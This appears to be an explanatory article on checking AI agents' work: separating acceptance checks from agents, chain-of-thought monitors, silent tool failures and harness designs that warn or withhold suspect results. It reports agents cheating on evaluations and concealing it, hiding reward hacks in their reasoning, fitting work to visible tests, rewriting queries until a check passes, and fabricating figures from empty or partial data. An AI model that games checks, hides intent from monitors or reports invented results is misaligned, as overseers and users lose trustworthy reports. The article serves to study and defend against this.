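METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting every attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The estimate of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same tasks.

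METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the post. METR says the review didn't lead it to change any conclusions.

### Degrees of separation

A developer can separate a check from the agent in several ways, and each protects against a different problem.

| Separation | Protects against | Does not protect against | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the same model rechecks its work in the same context | Slips that are obvious on a second look | Mistaken assumptions, and any wish to finish | Extra tokens |
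| Fresh context | Reliance on the agent's earlier reasoning and its own account | Errors that both models tend to make | Another model run, which has to work out the task again |
| Separate process, with read-only access for the agent | Changes to the check or its verdict | Work fitted to a check that the agent can read or run | Separate accounts, permissions or machines |
| Undisclosed tests | Work fitted to particular tests | Leaks, and gaps that the hidden tests share with the visible ones | A second set of tests, and replacements after a leak |
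| Evidence from a system the agent can't write to | False or altered records | True records that don't settle the question | Access to the outside system, and sometimes delays |
| A signal never used in training | A model that learns to satisfy or avoid the signal | A signal that was poor from the start | The improvement that training on it might bring |

A check can satisfy one row without satisfying another. A fresh reviewer may work from a record that the agent can edit, and a developer may store undisclosed tests in a folder that the agent can open. A good acceptance check often combines several rows. The critic that Zhang and colleagues tested, for example, had a fresh context and ran the work itself, but it sent its objections back to the agent, so the agent was still working towards a favourable verdict.

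The service an agent uses can provide evidence outside the agent's control. For the 12-document report, the document server's access log shows which documents the agent's account received, and the agent can't add an entry for document 9 without obtaining that document. A customer who can see the account can also provide such evidence, which may be one reason for the low rate of false success in Advani's telecom data. Evidence from the run also needs protection afterward. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

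The chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, is the clearest example of a signal that developers try to keep out of training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how a second model can read this text and flag, for example, a plan to subvert a test. When OpenAI penalized such thoughts in training, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model hid its intent, which made the chain of thought less useful as evidence. OpenAI recommended against strong optimization of the chain of thought.

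OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. One of them, according to The Indian Express, is that automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines don't cover deployed models. The rule is also easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's disclosure that graders had been able to see the chain of thought during some of its recent models' training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

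METR was reassured by OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer such problems, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

Leaving the chain of thought alone doesn't guarantee that it is informative. Hu and colleagues gave no reward for concealment, but the reasoning of their Gemma and Llama models hid or disguised nearly all confirmed hacks, compared with about 30% for the two Qwen models. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases, but the strict evaluator could still catch them by running the code.

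Continuous monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of model activity after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

### The case for letting the agent see its tests

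The main argument against separation is that agents work better with feedback. A programmer who can run the tests finds a mistake in minutes, and an agent can do the same. If a hidden check rejects report.html without explanation, the agent can't tell whether the source list is incomplete or a link is dead. Zhang and colleagues' critic raised the share of solved tasks because the agent received its objections and could act on them.

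SpecBench partly supports this argument. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. For the database task, the gap between visible and held-out scores shrank from 35 to 9 points, because the agent could now see which features failed together. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of tests with conflicting demands. In several other tasks, the gap barely changed. More visible tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but doesn't know what is missing.

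Visible tests can also improve the agent's work enough to make up for a weaker check. Suppose they raise the share of correct reports in the invented example from 60% to 90%, while a stays at 0.02. The false-pass rate would then have to rise from 0.10 to 0.60 before the share of passing reports that are wrong returned to 6.4%. If feedback helps this much and the agent fits its work to the tests only a little, the user is better off with visible tests.

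The usual reply is to let the agent run visible tests any number of times and have the harness apply a separate acceptance check only to the finished result. Suppose that 90% of reports are correct but the visible tests now pass 80% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 reports, 882 correct and 80 wrong ones pass, so 8.3% of the passing reports are wrong. A separate check with the original error rates would then pass 864 of the correct reports and 8 of the wrong ones, so only 0.9% of the reports that pass both checks would be wrong. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. If both checks miss the same errors, as both evaluators did with the stored answers in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the second check adds much less.

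The acceptance check must cover only what the user asked for, since an agent can't meet a requirement that nobody stated. The agent should therefore see the list of required outputs, even if it never sees the script that tests them.

Rejections are difficult to handle. If the harness returns a detailed reason and allows another attempt, the agent begins to work towards passing the acceptance check, which gradually becomes another visible test. Even a score alone reveals some information about the check. Prasad and colleagues list repeated queries of the same held-out data as a known cause of inflated results, and mention an attack that climbed a public leaderboard this way. The harness can limit the number of submissions or send rejected work to a person. It can also give the agent the failed test to learn from, as long as a new hidden test replaces it.

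### When separation is necessary

In the formula, optimization does harm by raising b, which it can do only if some wrong results can pass. A visible check is therefore good enough if it catches every wrong result. For example, if the task is to convert 300 amounts from euros to dollars at a fixed rate, a program can recalculate every amount, so even an agent that aims only to pass has to get them all right. Most checks are less complete. No script covers everything that could be wrong in a summary of 12 documents, so some wrong summaries can always pass.

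The more strongly an agent optimizes against a check, the more of the check's gaps it finds. An agent that makes one attempt, without knowing the check or having trained on it, will rarely hit a gap except by chance. An agent will find more through thousands of training attempts, a loop that continues until the check passes, or a search that keeps the best of many candidates. Strong optimization against an incomplete check is therefore the main reason to add a separate check.

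Whether the extra check is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. In the example with visible and separate checks, the harness runs 962 acceptance checks to stop 72 wrong reports, or about 13 checks for each one. It also rejects about 18 correct reports. This may be too much for an internal draft that a colleague will read closely anyway, but 13 checks are a small effort to stop a wrong report from reaching a regulator.

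If an error is irreversible, the check should also happen before the action takes effect. Finding a wrong payment the next morning doesn't bring the money back. The harness should hold the payment until the check has passed, and the agent shouldn't have permission to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for whole models, which must pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also describes several layers of protection, so that no single safeguard has to catch everything.

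Separation is necessary whenever the agent can edit the check, even if none of these other conditions applies, because the agent can then make any result pass, however complete the original check was. If every report passes, a is 0 and b is 1, and the formula reduces to 1 − p. In the first example, 40% of the accepted reports would be wrong, the same as with no check. This is usually easy to prevent, because the harness only has to keep the script, the list of required outputs, the log and the saved verdict outside the folders that the agent can change.

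## Whether agents notice failures that carry no error message

Suppose document 7 has 60 pages, but the server sends only the first 20 and returns a success status. The log shows a successful read, and the source list in report.html is complete. Unless the model notices that the text stops too early, it will write the report as if those 20 pages were the whole document. How often models notice such gaps limits what error reporting can achieve.

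### Successful responses with the wrong data

Real services do fail without returning an error message. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent a commercial database four versions of a query for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. Every response had the HTTP status code 200, which signals success, and none had an error field.

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
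|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The service accepts only `vp` for vice presidents, so the longer term matched nobody. It also expects a comma in the size range and ignored the range written with a hyphen, so the count is the same as without a size filter. An agent may suspect a mistake when it receives no results, but it has much less reason to doubt 160,884 results, even though most come from companies of the wrong size.

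Li and colleagues then sent slightly wrong values to services from 27 vendors, choosing mistakes that a language model might make, such as "ascending" for `asc`. They compared each response with the responses to a valid value and to a call that omitted the parameter. The outcome of the 219 altered calls depended on where the vendor had stated the permitted values. When the schema stated them in a form that a program could check, all 111 wrong values produced an error. When only the written description stated them, 44 of 61 failed silently. These counts exclude altered values that the server interpreted correctly.

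The 111 errors reveal little about the vendors, because 110 of them came from Monid, the service that passed on the calls, rejecting calls before they reached a vendor. They do show that a simple validator can turn a silent failure into an error if it has a list of permitted values. Such lists are rare, since only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions of web services had any limit that a program could check. The live tests covered only cheap, read-only services available through Monid, and the researchers are affiliated with the company that runs it.

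Data can also go missing between a working service and the agent. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, by Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, examined 15 scientific databases and tools and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. It traced 52 of them to the tools' programming interfaces and 25 to the wrappers. For example, the website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows how likely each peptide is to kill microbes or damage blood cells, but the database's programming interface omits both figures. A wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, drops the field that identifies which submissions contributed to a variant's overall classification.

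These numbers don't show how common silent failures are, because the tests targeted likely faults that a language model had found by searching the documentation. The researchers also observed, without giving a count, that the agent usually told the user when access was refused or a service was unavailable, but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete.

### Agents with an empty search result

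Li and colleagues measured how agents respond to a silent failure in a live service. They gave twelve models ordinary questions, such as how many people work in engineering at US companies, and let them search a database. The database accepted at least 17 departments, but its description gave only one example, "executive". Every model that searched the database chose a term it didn't recognize, in all 88 attempts.

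In another experiment, the agents could read the response, try again and then answer the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The agent had tried another value in only 11 of these, and it never found the right one. When searching for information security staff, models tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the database listed them under `it`. One model removed the filter and received 42,619,384 records.

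In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without a caveat. In 12%, it invented a figure. One model said that about 120,000 people work in human resources at US companies, although the tool had returned nothing.

Li and colleagues put the detection rate at 12%, but they counted a failure as detected only when the agent tried another value. Most answers contained some caveat, and an agent that warns that its filter may be wrong has noticed something. But a user who reads this warning can do less about it than the agent, which still had access to the tool.

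### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Wrong results can be harder to notice than empty ones, which at least look unusual. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) found in *Tools Fail* that models also tend to trust wrong results. In one test, they gave models a faulty calculator, and the models often accepted its incorrect answers.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured this in agents working on 24 longer tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, travel bookings and other services. Kraishan tested six models, one pair each from Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each pair had a reasoning model, which generates extended reasoning before it answers, and an ordinary model.

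Kraishan's software injected one fault into a run and then let the tools work normally again. Three types of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an explicit error. The fourth silently changed a correct result, for example by moving a number by 20% to 60% or removing an item from a list. Some runs had no fault. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, excluding those where the agent never triggered the planned fault.

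A judge model then read one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told whether there had been a fault. For runs without a fault, Kraishan used the 306 in which the call had succeeded.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a separate run without a fault |
|---|---|---|
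| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed explicit errors in 91.3% of trials overall and wrong values in 58.8%. The 58.8% overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. If they would have reported problems at that rate even without a wrong value, then the wrong value itself prompted a report in only about 44% of the trials where they would not have reported one anyway. The 95% confidence interval for the 58.8% is wide, from 45.7% to 71.2%.

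In the last column of the table, the final state was about as likely to match a clean run after a wrong value as after no fault. This could make wrong values look less harmful than they are, because Kraishan compared only the state of the simulated services, not what the agent told the user. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and repeats it, the user is misinformed even though the account itself is still correct.

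A human coder agreed with the judge in 85.9% of 92 cases sampled from the trials, so the measure is usable but imprecise. It also misses cases where an agent notices a problem but doesn't mention it.

### Reasoning models and written reasoning

In Kraishan's trials with a fault, reasoning models noticed problems less often than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, even though they spend more time thinking about each step. They changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, but were no better at reaching the right final state.

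Most of the evidence that reasoning models notice fewer failures comes from the Qwen family. The Qwen reasoning model noticed failures 16.6 points less often than its counterpart, compared with 6.2 points for the Claude model and 4.0 for the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek difference was not statistically significant, and the Claude difference disappeared in one of Kraishan's two analyses. Reasoning models may also work through a doubt before they write their visible message, in which case a judge that reads only that message would undercount the failures they notice.

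A second experiment suggests the opposite. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, had agents act without first writing out their reasoning. Fabrication after tool failures rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and for partial data from 38% to 52%. The share of correct answers hardly changed.

The two results can both be true. Kaynar and colleagues removed the step where an agent could write that a list looks incomplete. Kraishan compared ordinary models, which could still write such a remark, with models trained to reason for longer. Some written reasoning seems to help an agent catch bad data, but neither experiment shows that a reasoning model is safer.

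### Fabrication from partial data

Noticing a failure matters mainly because it affects what the agent tells the user. Kaynar and colleagues measured this with RetryRealistic, a test environment with real files, databases and file permissions, and a local web server. They wrote 30 tasks with known answers, each with at least one alternative route to the answer. They tested agents based on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

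The experiment had 2,100 runs with a planned fault of one of nine types. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the correct one and classified it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. Runs in which the agent gave no answer also counted as honest failures.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
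| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added those rows correctly but reported the result as "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was 48,750.

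The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of partial data, since the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the result had only one row. Permission denials were much harder to overcome, with only 6.6% correct answers, but the agent mostly admitted failure in response.

Overall fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type does explain more of the variance in fabrication, 6.1% compared with 3.8% for the model, but both shares are too small to predict a single run well.

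The researchers attribute fabrication to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts bad data when it first receives them and builds its answer on them. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. But partial data never produce a visible failure, so runs with partial data are in the low-retry group whatever the agent does. The comparison therefore doesn't show that more retries prevent fabrication. Retrying could not have repaired partial data in this environment, because the tool kept returning the same kind of faulty result.

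In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) also found tool output to be the weakest point. They altered tool descriptions, user requests, tool outputs and the runtime environment in 15,456 test cases with seven models, and altered outputs were the main cause of failed tasks.

### The same call with three different results

The nine faults affect different tools and tasks, so the table alone can't show whether the content of a result causes fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 27 tasks. They kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned.

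| Result | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

An empty result contains no error message, yet the rate of fabrication is only 3.8 percentage points higher than after a denial. With partial data, the rate is 15.4 points higher than with an empty result. Most of the increase in fabrication therefore comes from having something plausible to use, not from the missing error message.

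This also helps explain why the model tested by Sethi and colleagues gave far more dishonest answers after a redacted value than after an empty result, even though both came with a success status.

The size of the effect varies by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none after a clear denial, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% after a denial.

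### A monitor that waits for an error

Kaynar and colleagues also tested whether a second model could reduce fabrication. Their Monitor combines ordinary code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. After an error appears in the transcript, the model reviews each later step and can send the agent a correction, such as telling it to stop repeating a call that will never succeed.

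The Monitor also checks the final answer in up to four stages:

1. Code extracts the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool result.
2. If the answer has no value to check, the harness asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the answer from the rows that the agent received. This happens before any objection from the first stage, so that a correct total isn't mistaken for an invented number.
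4. In the remaining cases, the model checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one the user asked.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. An earlier version only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and it objected to 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

The Monitor lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of all runs with a planned fault and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. It added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, mostly for the step-by-step review. With the Monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

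With partial data, the Monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Its step-by-step review starts only after an error, and partial data don't cause one, so the Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs. The final checks can also miss incomplete data. If the agent adds up half a table and reports 32,000, the code recalculates the total from the same half and gets the same answer. With only the code checks, the fabrication rate was 40.7%, slightly higher than without a monitor.

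To catch this error, the Monitor would need information that the agent lacked, such as the full number of rows from the database.

### Correct, wrong and failed results at the same point

In most of these experiments, each agent reaches a fault by its own route, so some may have more evidence than others that a value is wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *RITE*. They stopped recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows at 167 points and prepared three versions of the history at each point: one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value and one with an explicit failure. Ten models then continued from these histories for up to 25 more steps.

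In one example, a customer mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions digital tokens for fans. A faulty profile tool returns "blockchain" as the customer's main interest instead of "local sports". Because "blockchain" is a valid label, an agent can recognize the error only by comparing the label with what the customer watches.

A result counted as noticed only if the agent identified the problem and acted on it, a stricter test than Kraishan's.

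| Measure | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Range for all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a plausible wrong value | 33.6% | 28.0% | 20.8% to 33.6% |
| Noticed an explicit failure | 57.9% | 59.4% | 46.8% to 59.4% |
| Solved the task after a correct value | 76.5% | 71.6% | 71.6% to 82.7% |
| Solved the task after a plausible wrong value | 40.3% | 36.3% | 27.7% to 40.3% |
| Solved the task after an explicit failure | 50.7% | 52.6% | 50.7% to 56.4% |

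Every model did better when a tool failed explicitly than when it returned a wrong value, which supports showing errors to the model. But even with an explicit error, the models solved only about half of the tasks.

The agents could usually have gotten the correct value by calling the original tool again, but across all ten models they did this in only 147 of 1,575 runs with a wrong value, or about 9%. When they noticed the problem, they solved 65.5% of the tasks if they called the tool again and 38.7% if they didn't.

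A second call recovered the correct value in only 87 of the 147 runs, and some agents then misused good evidence. One worked out the correct timestamps for a live broadcast but changed its definition of the opening phase and picked the wrong comment. Agents can therefore fail at noticing an error or at any of the steps that follow.

Wrong categories were especially hard to spot. When the tool returned a category that was too broad or too narrow, the agents noticed in 9.9% of runs, compared with 34.2% when it returned a number from a neighbouring range. Some errors were harmless. For example, an average viewing time of 64 seconds leads to the same decision as 77 seconds if the threshold is 60. But a judge model classified 146 of the 167 cases as ones where the wrong value would change the business outcome.

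The experiment is partly artificial because the agents inherited a history from a workflow. They might examine results more closely if they had made the calls themselves. The tasks also come from one type of business.

### When a surprising result is correct

An agent can't distrust every result that looks odd, because it often calls a tool to get information it doesn't have. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested the opposite skill from the experiments above. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, a tool returned a value that contradicted what a model was likely to remember, such as a share price different from the one in the model's training data, and the correct response was to use the tool's value.

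Grok-4.3 did best of the 19 models, calling the right tool and using its result faithfully in 86.33% of these tasks. Most failures occurred because a model didn't call the tool. Apart from two older Llama models, the models called the tool but ignored its result in at most 5.48% of the tasks, and added invented details in at most 2.42%.

These low rates are consistent with the high rates of fabrication after a failure, because none of Soni's tools returned an error or an incomplete result. They also show how readily models accept a tool's value over their own expectations. Accepting the value is right when a share price has changed but not when the price feed is broken, and the number may look the same in both cases. A model that questioned every surprising price would catch more of Kraishan's altered values but score badly on ToolFailBench.

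To tell a silent failure from a correct result, an agent needs other evidence, such as a second source, a date, or a limit that the value can't exceed. A fuel reading above the tank's capacity must be wrong, but a reading of 40 litres when the true amount is 30 might have no such clue.

### Why instructions help in some experiments

Whether a better prompt solves the problem seems to depend on the type of bad result. The required status line tested by Sethi and colleagues almost eliminated dishonest answers, but a similar-sounding instruction had no measurable effect in Kraishan's study, which involved a different type of bad result.

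| Instruction | Bad result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Write FAILED if the tool returned no usable value (Sethi and colleagues) | Mostly errors, empty results and visibly unusable values | Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87% |
| Report unavailable data and never invent a value (Kaynar and colleagues) | Permission denial | Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% |
| The same instruction | Partial data | Fabrication went from 38% to 40% |
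| Check after every call whether the result is what you expected (Kraishan) | Plausible wrong value | Noticing went from 60.6% to 59.6% |

An instruction to report unusable data helps if the model can detect that the data are unusable. Text such as "[REDACTED]" or "permission denied" provides that evidence, and the instruction specifies how to respond. The instruction doesn't help when the model mistakes half a table for the whole table, because reporting the total then seems consistent with the instruction.

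Kaynar and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation, because they used the same instruction, agents and tasks for both types of failure. Kraishan tested his instruction on only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so his result is weaker evidence about prompts in general.

Prompts can sometimes help with plausible errors too. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a short warning made models better at detecting wrong results. Kraishan suggests that these models had an easier task because they judged a single result on request, while his agents had to notice the fault in the middle of a longer task.

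Zhang, Lin and colleagues used their State Checker to tell the agent to treat every result as potentially unreliable and to consider, in a separate step before using it, whether to verify it. They tried this with three models on half of the test points. All three noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but they solved at most slightly more tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved no more than before.

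A prompt can therefore make an agent check more carefully. That helps only if the transcript contains a clue or another call can supply one, and the agent still has to use what it finds. For the shortened document 7, "compare the number of pages received with the number listed by the server" is a better instruction than "check each result", provided the server lists the number.

### Adding the missing signal

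A developer can also change the tool so that the agent doesn't need to notice failures that carry no error message. Li and colleagues added the accepted department names to the schema as a fixed list. The failures had occurred in all 88 attempts before this change, and occurred in none of the 89 attempts after it. The models usually chose a permitted value, and a validator could reject any other value.

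A fixed list of permitted values can't correct every misunderstanding. Another service described a car's condition as "used or new" but also accepted a separate code for certified pre-owned cars. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used ones in 23 of 23 attempts and received 21 plausible results. Adding the missing code to the schema fixed this case. A validator alone would not have caught the error, because "used" is a permitted value and the mistake was visible only when the search was compared with the user's request.

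Code can also inspect the results themselves. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a detector that checks tool responses against expected properties. On faults copied from real incidents, it caught 25 of the 30 that its rules could express as conditions on structured values, such as numbers and fields, but only 6 of the 27 in which the error was inside plausible text. It flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools, so it would rarely interrupt an agent, though nobody confirmed whether every flag was a real failure.

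These results suggest that the tool or harness should report missing fields, ignored filters and incomplete lists, because code can detect them more reliably than a model given no sign of a problem. The agent is still needed to catch errors in meaning, such as an interest in blockchain that doesn't fit a football fan, but the evidence gives little reason to rely on it alone.

### Tests that would settle the rest

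Newer models may notice more of these failures. The strongest agents in RITE were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Kaynar and colleagues used the newer Claude Opus 5.5 only to grade answers. They have released RetryRealistic, so other researchers could run current frontier models on the same tasks. The code for RITE is still under company review.

A test of whether agents notice silent failures should separate failures that leave a clue from those that don't. If a table's stated row count doesn't match its contents, a better model could notice. If a tool returns half the rows and no other source shows how many there should be, even a perfect model can't know that rows are missing. Mixing the two makes it impossible to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a lack of information.

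Researchers could also give agents the same half of a table with one of three labels: a plain success status, the note "200 of 400 rows returned", or an error status. Neither Sethi and colleagues nor Kaynar and colleagues tested this comparison. If the note alone prevents most fabrication, developers can keep partial data useful by labelling it accurately, but if agents ignore the note, more accurate error reports will not be enough to prevent fabrication.

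The same test also needs to include correct but surprising results, like those in ToolFailBench. Without them, an agent could score well by objecting to everything. The agents in Kraishan's study already reported a problem after about a quarter of successful calls, so a prompt that makes them more suspicious could also make them reject more correct results.

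## Whether to warn the agent or withhold a result that fails a check

When a check flags a result, the harness can pass it on with a warning or withhold it. An agent that receives a warning can look for another source, or still use the result if the check was wrong. Withholding the result stops the agent from repeating a bad value, but the user also loses any good value that the check wrongly rejected. The Monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested falls between these two options because it sends the agent corrections.

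*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of warning and withholding. Its system, SilentGuard, runs in the harness and tests each tool result. When a result fails a check, SilentGuard withholds it if the check is reliable enough, and otherwise adds a warning.

### The count identity

Suppose an agent asks a catalog of tissue samples how many liver records date from 2024. The service returns a number, and nothing in the response shows whether it applied both conditions. SilentGuard therefore sends two more queries, one for all liver records and one for liver records that don't date from 2024. Every liver record belongs to one of the two groups, so the two smaller counts must add up to the total. The numbers here are invented:

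| Query | Correct service | Service that ignores the year |
|---|---|---|
| liver and 2024 | 30 | 120 |
| liver and not 2024 | 90 | 120 |
| Sum of the two | 120 | 240 |
| liver | 120 | 120 |

In general, let N be the count that the service returns, C the condition under test and F the remaining conditions:

```
N(F and C) + N(F and not C) = N(F)
```

The harness repeats the test for every condition. Testing only the year would miss a service that ignores "liver", because its counts for 2024 and not 2024 would still add up to its count for "liver". Testing each condition takes two extra queries.

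If the identity fails, at least one of the three counts is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which one. If a service handles "liver and 2024" correctly but ignores the word "not", it returns 30 twice, and the harness rejects a correct answer. The identity can also hold when the counts are wrong. A service that includes batch 10 in a search for batch 1 makes the same mistake in every query, so its counts still add up. The identity also assumes that every record either meets a condition or doesn't. Records with no year could break it on a service that works as designed, though it held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried.

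### Other checks and the rule for acting on them

The parameter check compares a request with the service's published list of parameters. If the agent uses a filter name that isn't on the list, the harness stops the call and returns an error. If the name is valid, the harness can repeat the query with a different value. An unchanged result count suggests that the service ignored the filter. When the service returns a list of records, the harness can check that each record meets the conditions, that none appears twice and that the length of the list matches the reported total.

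Many tools cannot be tested this way. For these, SilentGuard uses learned checks, which are patterns that held in earlier correct responses. For example, a price was always positive, or a delivery date never came before the order date. A pattern may have held only by chance, so a learned check can flag a correct response. SilentGuard estimates the rate of these false alarms as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of correct responses in which the pattern held. It assumes a rate of zero for the count identity and other exact checks.

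The harness then follows a fixed rule:

1. If the result passes every check, release it unchanged.
2. If it fails, repeat the call once and release the new result if that passes.
3. If it fails again and a failed check has an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1%, withhold the value.
4. Otherwise, release the value with a warning that names the failed property and other tools that could do the same step.

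A learned check needs at least 98 correct examples to reach the 1% cutoff. None had more than 52 in these experiments, so SilentGuard withheld results that failed exact checks and warned the agent about results that failed learned checks.

When the harness withholds a count, it tells the agent not to guess, but to try a different query or answer that the count cannot be determined. If the agent reports an unchecked count anyway, the harness rejects the answer up to twice and then answers "cannot be determined" itself. It also rejects a count if the query behind it is looser than others in the run, so an agent can't report the checked total for "liver" as the answer for "liver and 2024".

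### Warnings and withholding on seven open models

Dip and colleagues built a benchmark of 36 questions, each about how many of 400 synthetic records meet two or three conditions. The catalog returned only a count, so the agent couldn't inspect the records. The researchers used six faults, including dropping the last condition, replacing "and" with "or", and capping every total at five. With each fault, the catalog still returned a success status, and the fault repeated on every call.

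They tested seven open-weight models, from Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters to Nemotron-3-Ultra with 550 billion. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| What the harness does | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct on tasks without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warns | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warns and names recovery tools | 37.2% | 9.8% | 52.9% | 82.5% |
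| Warns, and the prompt permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Accepts only checked counts but leaves the failed one visible | 8.8% | 3.0% | 88.2% | 86.3% |
| Withholds (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The plain warning barely helped. The agents seem to have registered it but still gave the number. After an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence averaged 0.43, compared with 1.00 on tasks without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Permission to answer "cannot be determined" helped a lot, but only when combined with the warning. A prompt that gave this permission and urged caution, without any check, left 73.3% of answers wrong.

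SilentGuard's message also includes this permission, so comparing 70.1% with 1.7% exaggerates the effect of withholding. Comparing 18.2% with 1.7% is fairer. The 18.2% is an average across models whose rates ranged from 0% to 59%, while no model exceeded 3.7% with SilentGuard. A developer who knows that a model responds to warnings could rely on them, but one who switches between models has a stronger reason to withhold results that fail a check.

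Hiding a number that failed a check seems to help even when the harness already refuses unchecked answers. When the number stayed visible, agents often rewrote the query until a version passed, then reported that version's count. This accounted for 130 of the 266 wrong answers, compared with 13 of 52 under SilentGuard, which hides the number. But SilentGuard also repeats the call and adds a checklist to the prompt, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the number.

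### A judge with and without the check's results

On the same benchmark, Dip and colleagues tested what a reviewing model needs to see in order to help. They had gpt-oss-120b judge each filtered count as trustworthy or suspect, in some runs with the results of the extra queries and in others with only the task, the request and the response. The harness either passed the verdict to the agent as advice or blocked suspect results.

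| Evidence for the judge | Wrong answers if the judge advises | Wrong answers if the harness blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Request and response only | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Also the results of the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

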